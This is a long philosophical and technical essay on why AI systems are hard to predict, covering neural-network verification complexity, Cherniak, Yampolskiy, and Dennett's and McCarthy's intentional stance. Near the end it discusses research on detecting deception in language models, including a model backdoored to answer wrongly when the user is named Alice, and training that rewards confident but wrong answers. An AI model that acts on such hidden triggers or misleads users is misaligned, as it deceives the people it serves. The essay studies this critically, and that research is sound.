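*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) counts Rice's theorem among the results closely related to unpredictability. It also quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, who take Turing and Church to have shown that nobody can ensure certain properties of an algorithm without running it. Their claim is misleading because running a program doesn't settle the matter either. A program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. Rice's theorem also rules out only a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program halts, and the proof is trivial for a program that prints one word and ends.

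Strictly speaking, neither theorem applies to a language model with bounded input. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and its developers limit how much it can read and write, so it always stops. The number of possible inputs is finite, and a complete list of the model's responses to them would settle any question about its behaviour. The same holds for any real computer. Turing calculated that the Manchester machine had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with roughly 50,000 digits. If the machine runs without new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same sequence of states forever. Running it for one more step than it has states would therefore show whether it halts.

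Nobody can carry out either procedure. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Cherniak (1988) imagined a computer that checks one case in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had been running since the big bang, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ cases, too few to cover every combination of true and false for 138 independent statements. Designers are right to worry that they can't check everything, but the reason is the number of cases, not undecidability.

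### Proving facts about a network

Verification tools try to prove, without testing each input, that a whole range of inputs to a network leads only to acceptable outputs. Similarly, we can prove that squares are never negative without squaring every number.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, analysed how hard it is to determine whether any input within certain limits produces an output within certain other limits. For example, the input limits might allow small changes to a photograph of a stop sign, and the output limits might include any output that classifies it as something else. They considered networks whose units compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

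For any given choice of which units pass their number on and which give zero, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But k units allow up to 2ᵏ such choices, so each extra unit can double the work of trying them all. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

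Their proof, which repairs gaps in an earlier one by Katz and colleagues, starts from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find values of true and false that satisfy every clause. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute the logic with

not(x) = 1 − x

or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

The second expression is 0 when all three inputs are 0, and 1 when at least one is 1. Another part of the network checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1, and a final unit adds up the satisfied clauses. The total can equal the number of clauses if and only if the formula has a solution. A fast, fully general verification tool would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Verification stays this hard even for networks with one hidden layer, one output, and weights that take only three values.

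This is a result about the worst case, and it shows that no fast general method exists only if P and NP differ. Computer scientists used to make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time that grows like 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists in the field, the new algorithm's running time is a polynomial multiplied by

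2^O(n log log n / √log n)

This grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. The result about networks still holds because NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis, but nobody can now use the hypothesis to estimate how long verification must take.

In practice the tools do much better than the worst case suggests. The leading ones start with a range for each input and calculate the range each layer's values can fall in. If the final range is acceptable, they have a proof. If it is too wide to tell, they split the problem, for example according to whether a given unit outputs zero, and try again on each part. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions within the time limits, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. An AI model wrote most of Vibecheck over two months.

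These successes mostly concern small networks or narrow questions. Ladner and colleagues report that the largest network had 138 million weights, under a seven-hundredth of the number in the example above, and that the questions about it concerned small changes to the pixels of given images. The vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, because the proposers had cut down their layers to make verification feasible. Even for small image classifiers trained to be robust, the best tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each.

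One set of questions did involve language. A language model turned sentences into lists of numbers, and the tools examined a small network of about 4,000 weights that sorted these lists into two classes. Each proof covered a box in this space of numbers that contained various rewordings of a sentence. The proof did not cover rewordings outside the box or check the language model itself. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), which proposes using the mathematical theory of simple abstract machines to predict what particular language-model architectures can and cannot do, still describes formal guarantees for such models as an unmet need.

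Even with faster tools, designers would still have to write down what the tools should prove. "No change of this size alters the classification" is easy to state in numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula for "the reply does not mislead the user".

### Processes without shortcuts

A designer who can predict a system by running a copy may still want a faster method. The formula n(n + 1)/2, for example, gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to n without adding them one by one. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that finding its result takes roughly as many steps as the process itself. He thought this was common even among very simple programs, such as those that update a row of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

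This general principle is inferred from many examples. Complexity theorists have proved that some computations have no large shortcut, but that doesn't establish that the calculation inside a given language model is one of them. If it is, a designer can know in advance what the system will do only if her copy runs faster or starts earlier. Wiener had already worried about machines that act faster than people can follow.

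Irreducibility also concerns predicting every detail of a process, which people seldom need to do. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy cites, found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one tracks their large-scale behaviour and ignores the small-scale detail. A designer who wants to know whether a model will refuse a request can similarly ignore the exact wording of the reply, because thousands of differently worded replies all count as refusals.

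### Programs too large to debug

Designers can fail to understand or predict ordinary programs for reasons that do not depend on any theorem about computation. Cherniak argued that nobody could adequately check a program that reproduced the whole human mind, even if somebody managed to write it. He estimated that it would contain between one and ten million elements, including words, facts, memories and skills. He also expected it to be "branchy", with an enormous number of paths between states, and a kludge, meaning a patchwork of special rules. It would have to use quick methods that sometimes give wrong answers, because fully correct methods would take far too long.

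A large program is uncheckable because its parts depend on one another, not because of its size alone. A large disk also has many parts, but they are nearly independent, so a manufacturer can test a sample of them. In a branching program, a fault in one place can spread in ways that no sample of separate parts would reveal. Cherniak cited earlier studies which found that even properly tested software still had about one bug for every 100 statements, and that corrections tended to contain more errors than the original code.

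He considered two remedies, formal proof and statistical testing. At the time, only very short programs had been proved correct, one or two pages long by one account and under 500 lines by another. He thought the proof for a large program would be so long that people would find it as hard to trust as the program itself. This objection is now much weaker. Computers can check very long proofs step by step, as they did with the four colour theorem, so people need to trust only a relatively small checking program.

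Cherniak's worry about testing has lasted better. To learn from a sample how well a program works, a tester has to know which situations matter and how often they will come up, and that depends on what people want from the program. If the program uses quick methods known to be imperfect, the tester also has to decide which mistakes are acceptable. He doubted that anyone could specify this clearly for something as general as a mind. Testers face the same difficulty with a language model that people use for homework, legal advice and company.

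Weizenbaum blamed incomprehensible programs largely on how people had built them, but Cherniak thought a program of the mind would remain unmanageable however carefully its programmers worked. He left open whether some large programs could be checked and whether people could build a program of the mind. He expected that people could grasp its general plan and manage any small part they could separate cleanly from the rest. He also allowed that a simpler program, organised quite differently from the human mind, might be just as intelligent.

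Cherniak's description fits a trained network only partly, because the code that runs the network can be short and regular while the complexity is in the weights. He expected networks to make evaluation even harder, and their designers do have difficulty isolating the small parts that he thought people could manage. But he reached this view by estimating sizes and comparing structures, so it gives a reason to expect difficulty without showing how much of a given network people can come to understand.

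### Predicting something more capable

A system may be hard to predict simply because it is better at its task than the person making the prediction. Yampolskiy turned the argument about Deep Blue's moves into a general proof about superintelligence, which he defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could predict all its decisions, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

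This argument works only for a person without help. Someone with a copy of the system can predict its decisions by running it and then make the same decisions, but that doesn't make her superintelligent, just as owning a calculator doesn't make her good at arithmetic. The argument also rules out only predicting every decision. A system can be smarter than any person overall and still make many choices that anyone could foresee, such as stopping at a red light. Yampolskiy accepts part of this, saying that his result allows statistical predictions that are better than chance.

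How much a system surprises us can't in general be proportional to how much more intelligent it is than we are, but he suggests this as a rule of thumb. A coin toss is hard to predict even though a coin has no intelligence. He also quotes a passage from Arbital saying that an AI less competent than a human might be unpredictable because it looks for solutions in unfamiliar places.

Predicting who will win is often easier than predicting how. The rating system that chess players use estimates a player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, by

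expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player rated 400 points higher should score about 0.91 per game, and anyone can calculate this without knowing a single move. But the ratings come from the results of many earlier games under the same rules. Yampolskiy writes that Deep Blue's developers could predict only that it would try to win, "and win it did". It also lost the 1996 match, and a machine facing a task for the first time has no record from which to calculate the odds.

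Knowing what outcome a system will reach may also not be enough. Yampolskiy points out that there are many ways to reach almost any goal, most of them with unwanted side effects. A passenger who trusts his driver to get him to the airport may still want to know whether the driver will run red lights.

### Accurate and complete explanations

In a companion paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argued that advanced systems will make some decisions for which no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His example is a network that decides on a mortgage from a hundred facts about the applicant. Listing all hundred facts and every weight would be useless to her, while giving only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

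This treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had earned 5,000 euros more, with everything else the same. This explanation leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it may be exactly true, and she can understand it. The example does show a trade-off between completeness and simplicity, which also applies to explanations of the weather or a war.

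Yampolskiy supports his conclusion with two results from mathematics, one of which concerns compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all without losing information. He infers that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the full model. But the counting argument shows only that some strings can't be shortened, and most of those look random. A network that has learned from regularities in its data may be far from random. Explaining one decision also requires only the information that mattered for that decision, not enough to reconstruct the whole model.

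The other result is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Yampolskiy matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions are impossible to explain. This argument confuses why a machine made a decision with whether the decision was right. A wrong decision still has causes, even though no one can prove it correct. The causes of a network's output form a finite calculation that anyone with enough time can verify line by line, so Gödel's theorem sets no limit here. Yampolskiy concedes that his matching may not preserve what the decisions are about, but if it doesn't, it can't support a conclusion about explaining them.

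The claim about human limits is still plausible. As he notes, one could convert a network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which a person could read but not understand. Some decisions may depend on so many factors at once that any short account leaves out something important. People have to examine the system to find out whether that is true of a particular decision, and no impossibility theorem settles it in advance.

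### What designers can still predict

Designers can avoid some of these obstacles by building a more restricted system. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. The 2026 competition included 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and takes five numbers as input, so tools can prove facts about whole regions of possible encounters. For some control systems described by two to six numbers, tools had to prove a safety property for every state within fixed bounds. The restrictions limit such networks to one narrow job each.

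When a system is too large to verify, designers can still estimate how often it fails. If they test n inputs drawn at random from those the system will meet in use and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p. Three thousand tests without a failure support a limit of one failure in a thousand, which would still allow a thousand failures a day in a system that answers a million questions a day. The calculation also assumes that future questions resemble the tested ones. It doesn't cover a user who searches for the one input that causes a failure, so designers still face Cherniak's question of which situations to sample. How well such estimates work for current models has to be measured.

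People can also limit what a system can do without predicting what it will try. If a company lets an AI agent make purchases from an account that holds 200 euros and has no overdraft, the agent can't spend 300, whatever its weights are. The company then relies on the bank's software, which has to refuse one kind of payment and is simple enough for people to check. This prevents overspending, but the agent could still spend the 200 euros on the wrong things.

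## How beliefs and goals are used to predict a machine

A designer who can't work out a machine's next move from its program in time can still predict the move as an opponent would. Dennett recommended the intentional stance for this reason in 1971. He thought the best chess computers were already "too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance".

### Predicting a chess move

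The predictor first has to determine the machine's goals, constraints, and information. In chess, the goals are checkmate and lesser aims such as winning pieces and defending one's own, each with some weight. The constraints are the rules and the starting position. The information is what the machine has about the present position, including any errors. The predictor then works out which move would be most rational given all this, and predicts that the machine will make it.

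Suppose a program plays White in a game that begins 1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6 3 d4 exd4 4 Nxd4 Nxd4. Each side has lost a pawn, and Black's knight has just captured a white knight. White has 35 legal moves. Only one of them, queen takes knight, wins the piece back, and Black can't capture the queen in return. Any other move leaves White a knight behind. Anyone who assumes that the program has the goal of winning and correct beliefs about the position will immediately predict the queen move, without needing to know whether the program examines twenty positions or twenty billion.

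The method does much worse at the start of the same game. White has 20 legal moves, and strong players regularly choose any of four: they advance the king's pawn, the queen's pawn or the queen's bishop's pawn two squares, or bring out the king's knight. The goals, rules and information are as clear as before, but they don't single out a move. If the program is equally likely to choose each of the four, a predictor who guesses one of them will be right a quarter of the time, compared with one time in twenty if he guessed at random among all the legal moves. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimated that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves in chess.

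Even when there is a single best move, the predictor may not be a good enough player to find it. He may also misjudge what information the machine has. Dennett's example was his own weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, which would affect the computer's best move only if the computer had information about it. Stored information counts only if the machine can act on it. A program that never consults its library of openings is like a man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he can't read.

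### Breakdown and poor design

Suppose the program moves a pawn on the edge of the board instead of taking the knight. Perhaps a programmer typed the wrong value for knights, so the program counts them as nearly worthless. Someone who follows the instructions will predict the pawn move, but an opponent who assumes the program is well designed will not. Or perhaps the program is correct, but a faulty memory chip changed the value during the game. Then someone who follows the instructions will also be wrong, and only someone who examines the hardware could have predicted the pawn move.

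The design stance therefore fails when a part breaks down. The intentional stance assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so a breakdown or a poor design can make it fail. The physical stance still works after a breakdown, because broken parts obey the laws of nature too, but the predictor would have to measure and calculate an enormous number of things. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) describes how people move towards the intentional stance to save effort, and move back when its predictions turn out to be inaccurate.

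The same person can use all three stances without contradicting himself. In Dennett's account, the machine's opponent uses the intentional stance, its redesigner the design stance and its repairman the physical stance. Murray Campbell played against Deep Blue's predecessor and also worked on its program, so he could look for its strongest reply during a game and read its code afterwards. Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical, since a player who refuses to treat the computer as if it had goals will probably lose.

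Going back to the design stance is harder with a trained network. Vermaas and colleagues point out that Dennett used "design stance" in two senses. One is assigning a function to each part, as someone does when they buy an old flat-iron to use as a doorstop. The other is working out what the designer intended. Deep Blue's engineers could do both because they had given its parts their functions. Nobody chose a trained network's weights, so a researcher can only propose functions for its parts and test whether those functions predict its behaviour.

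### Why ascribe beliefs to a program we can read?

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, considered a program whose complete listing we possess. McCarthy was the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. He granted that we could find out the program's behaviour by simulating it, without any concept of belief, but gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it anyway:

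1. We usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and the facts we can gather may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
2. A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or we may know too little about the program's surroundings to simulate them. We may be able to predict the effects of its beliefs without a computer.
3. Ascribing beliefs may lead to general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could give us.
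4. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. Someone can diagnose a false belief and then read only enough of the program to find out how the program represents it and what caused it.
6. The difference between this program and another may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

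All six reasons concern limits on what people can find out and use, and none implies that the listing is incomplete. Most apply to neural networks as well as to handwritten programs, but the fifth is much weaker for neural networks because it depends on a designer's plan for the parts.

McCarthy's most practical example is an operating system that shares one computer among many users. Such systems often ran for years while people who hadn't written them made small changes. Suppose a user complains that the system won't run his program. A maintainer might suppose the system believes that the user has used up his quota, that he has only just had a turn, or that his program needs a resource that isn't available. Each possibility suggests something to check, such as the record of his quota. McCarthy observed that people can often test such hypotheses with surprisingly little understanding of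 how the system works inside. So a maintainer who lacks what Naur called the theory of the program can still find some of its faults.

McCarthy also ascribed beliefs to thermostats, partly to provoke people who thought this was mere sloppiness. His thermostat can have only three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. Its goal is that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about anything else, even whether the heating is on. It doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our language. McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs or goals to it. Ascribing them helps when we consider thermostats in general, because their mechanisms vary more than the beliefs we would ascribe to them.

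When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A valve had stuck, so hot water kept flowing after a controller had signalled for it to stop, and a plumber had to replace it. Ascribing beliefs to the thermostats gave McCarthy two sensible things to check, but no ascription of beliefs could have predicted that the valve would break down.

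### Concepts that belong to a simplified theory

Someone who reads the whole program listing may find nothing in it that looks like a belief. McCarthy expected this, because he thought some concepts have meaning only within an approximate theory, which describes some aspects of the world and ignores the rest. We can't make these concepts more precise than the theory allows.

He imagined a ski instructor who says that a pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. A colleague disagrees and says the pupil fell because he hadn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right. They can settle the question because they share a theory of skiing in which one can change the bend of the knees and leave the rest as it was, without working out everything else that would have been different if the pupil had bent his knees.

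McCarthy also put this in mathematical terms. Suppose a theory describes some situation by three quantities x, y and z, which determine a fourth:

u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5

If all three quantities are now 1, the statement "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true in the theory, because there we can change x alone. In the real world, whatever raised x might also have changed y, so the statement might be neither definitely true nor definitely false.

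Statements about a machine's beliefs work the same way. "The program took the knight because it believed its queen would be safe" implies that the program would have moved differently if only that belief had been different. A theory of beliefs and goals lets us imagine this single change, even though there may be no change to the circuits or weights that affects only that belief. McCarthy wrote that a useful concept of this kind "may seem to vanish if examined too closely". If he is right, failing to find the belief in the machine's workings doesn't show that the explanation was false.

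This method would be too easy to defend if we could ascribe any beliefs we liked. When a prediction fails, people tend to explain the failure by changing the information or goals they have ascribed. If the program leaves the knight alone, its opponent will suspect a trap before he suspects that the program is stupid. McCarthy therefore proposed to judge whole sets of beliefs together. A good set should be fairly consistent, include the obvious consequences of its members, change sensibly when new information arrives, and make the machine's behaviour reasonably rational. It should also be as small as possible, so a stone that just lies there gets no beliefs. He compared this to solving a coded message, where nobody proves that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short.

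He thought that, by these standards, Dennett had ascribed too much to chess programs. Their beliefs were almost always about particular positions, and no program of the time could represent the general idea that Black has a weak pawn and that White might gain by putting pressure on it. An opponent who ascribed this plan to the program might still predict the right move.

### What does successful prediction show?

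The Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton of the eighteenth century, had a human player hidden in its cabinet. An opponent could predict its moves by looking for good ones, and this would have worked just as well if the cabinet had contained only machinery. Dennett accepted that such successful predictions don't confirm any particular picture of how a system works inside, but philosophers disagree about what else they show.

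Instrumentalists treat beliefs and goals as devices for calculating what a system will do. Some of what Dennett wrote in 1971 fits this view. He said that his definition doesn't require a chess computer to really have beliefs, and that someone who speaks of its "information-store" instead of its beliefs will predict the same moves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this view to today's chatbots. It treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy with no metaphysical implications, and argues that anyone who claims a model really has intentions needs separate evidence.

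This is a sensible warning, but pure instrumentalism is hard to maintain. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in the early 1980s, Stich (2011) noticed that even Dennett didn't quite maintain it. Dennett had conceded that we would be shaken to discover that some "people" were organic puppets that Martians controlled by radio. But the puppets would be just as predictable as before. If the discovery makes us doubt that they have beliefs, we must mean more by "belief" than a convenient way to predict behavior.

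Dennett's later answer was that a belief is a pattern in behaviour, and that patterns can be real. Dennett explained this with pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the printing is perfect, a short rule is enough. If a few dots have come out wrong, the sender can add a list of exceptions. It takes about 10 bits to name one dot among 900, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so nine wrong dots add only about 90 bits. More generally, if a fraction p of the dots are wrong at random, the best code needs about

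900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

bits on average, plus the rule. This comes to about 730 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half of them are wrong it comes to 900, so the rule saves nothing and the picture looks random. Dennett's test for a real pattern is whether some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. The pattern is there even if nobody has found that description.

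The same test applies to a record of chess moves. Without a theory of the player, we need log₂ 35, or about 5.1, bits to specify which of 35 legal moves the player made. If assuming that the player wants to win rules out ninety per cent of those moves, we save log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per move, or about 130 bits over forty moves. Moves that break the pattern take extra bits to record, as the wrong dots do.

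Dennett argued that ascribing beliefs and goals saves even more calculation in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with three turns on, and every other cell turns off, so anyone can calculate the next state perfectly. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. To find its next move, an observer who knows only the rule would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but one who recognises a chess player, and knows which cells stand for which moves, can look for a good move in her head. McCarthy had already imagined robots living in this world. They could know its physics completely, but their simulations would always fall behind events, so he thought they would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one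 another.

Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data. One may bet using a simple rule that is often wrong, while the other uses a complicated rule that takes more work but is wrong less often. Dennett pointed out that both can get rich, and he saw no need to decide that only one pattern is real. On this view, which philosophers call interpretationism, having beliefs just means behaving in ways that can be widely and reliably predicted from those beliefs.

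### Realism about machine beliefs

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them, so a pattern in behaviour was not enough. Dennett's example of two robots, which Stich retells, shows how his view differs from Fodor's. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that closely copy those of a woman called Mary. The other, Sally, responds as Ruth does but computes her responses in a different way. Dennett ascribed the same beliefs to all three because doing so predicts their actions equally well, whereas Fodor would first have had to examine Sally's internal processes.

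List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that if we can't explain a system well without treating it as an agent, this is evidence that it really is one. This form of realism doesn't depend on finding a separate structure for each belief. The evidence is distinct from agency itself, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability to drive. He compares belief in agents to belief in gravity, which we accept because it explains so much.

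In List's account, a system has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and whose beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. He argues that a deterministic program could meet this condition. A game-playing program's exact state may allow only one opening move, but a description of its goals and information leaves several open, and he thinks this description is what matters for choice.

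List denies that a chess computer is an agent. He thinks we could explain it equally well as a mechanism that takes each position to the next according to a fixed rule. That is doubtful, because the rule must either list far more positions than anyone could write down or refer to the program's own scoring of moves. List concedes in a note that a rule of the second kind may not really eliminate the idea of choice. He also says we could count a system as an agent if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. By that standard, Deep Blue would be an agent for an opponent at the board. But the weather is also too complex for us to explain mechanically, and it is not an agent, so realists need some positive reason to speak of beliefs.

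Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers such a reason. He would allow explanations by belief and desire only where they unite behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. If all a sea creature does is wave its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, we don't need to say that it wants food. If another animal digs, climbs and waits in ambush in response to different sights and smells, perhaps the only thing its actions have in common is that they tend to get it food. In saying that it wants food, we then describe something that a list of stimuli and responses would leave out. A thermostat fails this test, because a single mechanism explains everything it does. McCarthy could reply that different thermostats share no single mechanism, but Bennett's condition concerns what one creature or machine does on different occasions.

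### Machines and people who make mistakes

No one is ideally rational, and Stich thought this was a devastating problem for Dennett's rationality assumption. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. An ideally rational boy couldn't make this mistake, so a theory that ascribes only rational beliefs can't describe it.

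Stich also imagined Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to stop a dangerous operation, which ends in an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of trouble, but nobody could have known that the data implied it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. An ideally rational engineer believes everything that follows from his data, so he would not have Oscar's excellent excuse. Turing had objected to the same idealisation.

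Dennett anticipated part of this objection in 1971. He said that we tolerate some irrationality and go on ascribing beliefs to a mouse after we have tricked it. But if we find more and more faults in a creature's reasoning, predictions from its beliefs become harder to make, and eventually we have to return to the design stance. He didn't want to build a permitted amount of error into the idea of belief, just as we wouldn't say that the rules of a group's chess allow three illegal moves per game because its poor players made that many without noticing.

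Stich replied that we can still coherently describe people as having beliefs when they make ordinary mistakes, such as miscalculating a bank balance. In a passage Stich quotes, Dennett later accepted that people correct their predictions using what they have learned about how others actually think, but he insisted that they add this knowledge to a basic framework of rationality. In another passage, he described a chess player who predicts that his opponent will forget about a knight once the queen moves.

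We can use a machine's goals to predict what it will do even if it isn't ideally rational, as long as it pursues them sensibly within its limits. Suppose a chess player knows that a program looks only four moves ahead. He can offer it a pawn whose capture will lead to the loss of a rook on the sixth move, and predict that it will take the pawn. His prediction combines the program's goal with a fact about its design.

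Dennett also needed a reason to expect rationality. For animals he appealed to natural selection, which he thought would favour true beliefs. Stich answered that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that gets sick once and then avoids every similar food will be wrong about most of those foods, but it may live longer. Training raises the same problem for AI models, since it favours outputs that score well. If the people who score a model's answers prefer confident ones, the model may learn to sound confident even when it is wrong. Anyone who predicts its answers by assuming that it aims at the truth will then make systematic mistakes.

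In Stich's theory, we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal. We easily understand mistakes that we might have made, but we don't know what to say about someone whose reasoning is very different from ours. This explains why a program that falls into a trap can seem quite human. It also suggests that people will have the most trouble predicting a machine that makes mistakes they can't imagine making themselves.

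### Language models

The game fixes a chess program's main goal and the position shows most of its information, but a language model's goal and information are both uncertain. By 1987 Dennett had a more general method, which Vermaas and colleagues quote. The predictor works out which beliefs a system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and works out its desires in the same way. The predictor then expects the system to act on those beliefs and desires. But a language model's purpose is hard to state. Pretraining rewarded it for predicting text, later training rewarded it for giving helpful answers, and a user may ask it to play a villain.

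Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also explain the same behavior. As Dennett noted, a man who stands under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry. Likewise, when a language model makes a false statement, we could explain the same sentence by saying that the model has the facts wrong and is trying to be accurate, that it has them right and is trying to mislead, or that it is playing a character who lies.

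Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show how much this matters to researchers at Google DeepMind who need clear examples of a model trying to deceive. They discuss a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Like Bennett's sea creature, it probably has no aim concerning what Alice believes, because its response to her name explains everything it does. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. To find out whether the dog is trying to fool its owner, one could watch what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can similarly vary a model's situation, but a new prompt may also change what the model believes, so a model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may be honest both times.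 Smith and colleagues conclude that it is difficult at best to establish the beliefs and goals of current models, and that there may not always be a definite answer.

McCarthy's comparison with coded messages helps to explain why. A single reply from a language model is like a very short coded message, because several different sets of beliefs and goals will fit it. Replies across many carefully varied situations will rule out most of these sets, though perhaps more than one will remain.

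Some philosophers doubt that machines have beliefs or goals at all. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the intentional stance, which treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals in order to predict it, is a harmless shortcut for thermostats but causes real confusion with language models, because their fluent replies lead people to keep taking the stance after it has stopped being a mere convenience. Its main evidence is that some users believe a chatbot cares about them. Those users may well be mistaken, but we can predict that a model will name Paris as the capital of France without assuming that it cares about anyone. The argument is therefore a reason not to infer feelings from fluent text, but a much weaker reason not to use beliefs and goals for prediction.

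List considers the more direct objection that a model has no stable beliefs if it answers differently from one prompt to the next. He quotes Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a model trained only to predict text may still develop something that works as a belief, because an accurate picture of the world helps it to predict. People similarly need to get the facts right to work out how to travel from Prague to Toronto. This is a reason to look for beliefs in language models, but it doesn't show that any particular model has them, and Levinstein and Herrmann treat the question as largely empirical. Researchers have begun to investigate it by examining what happens inside the networks.

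Predictions also depend on what we ascribe the goals to. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to play a dishonest car dealer and then asks about a car's mileage. If we ascribe goals only to the dealer, we will predict a false figure. If we ascribe to the assistant the goal of following the user's instructions, we will also predict an honest answer once the user ends the game. By Dennett's test, the second ascription is better because it covers both parts of the conversation. We will have to revise it if the assistant keeps lying after the game ends.

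## Where psychological descriptions fail to explain

A user may correctly predict that an assistant will answer honestly once a game of pretence ends, without knowing why it will. She can say that it wants to follow her instructions, which fits its behaviour, but this doesn't tell her how the network came to behave as if it had that goal, or what would make it stop. Critics object, among other things, that such explanations are circular. Dennett, who defended beliefs and goals as tools for prediction, largely agreed.

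### The loan of intelligence

A doctor in one of Molière's plays explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. In Dennett's account, the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected that explanations by belief and desire are just as empty, because it is too easy to find a belief and a desire to fit whatever someone has done. Dennett thought Skinner had noticed a real weakness. An explanation by beliefs and goals assumes that the system is rational, so it can't also explain how it manages to be rational.

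Dennett argued that anyone who calls an event inside a system a signal, a message or a command takes out a "loan of intelligence", because a message has no effect unless something understands it. Suppose someone explains a chess program's move by saying that one part warned another that the knight was in danger. The second part now needs enough intelligence to understand a warning, so the explanation only moves the puzzle from the whole program to one of its parts. To repay the loan, we have to show how parts that understand nothing can do the same work. We can do this for a handwritten chess program, where one part calculates a lower score for positions in which White has one fewer knight, and another compares the scores and keeps the highest.

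People can make good predictions by assuming that a system is intelligent, without explaining how its intelligence works. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The rest might mishear him, refuse to cooperate or make a slip of the tongue. He expected the prediction to hold just as well for Martians, if we could talk to them. It works because mathematicians can get the answer right and want to, regardless of how they do it. One might remember the answer from school, another might add up five sevens, and a third might take half of seventy. This is why Dennett thought such successes neither confirm nor disconfirm any account of how a system works.

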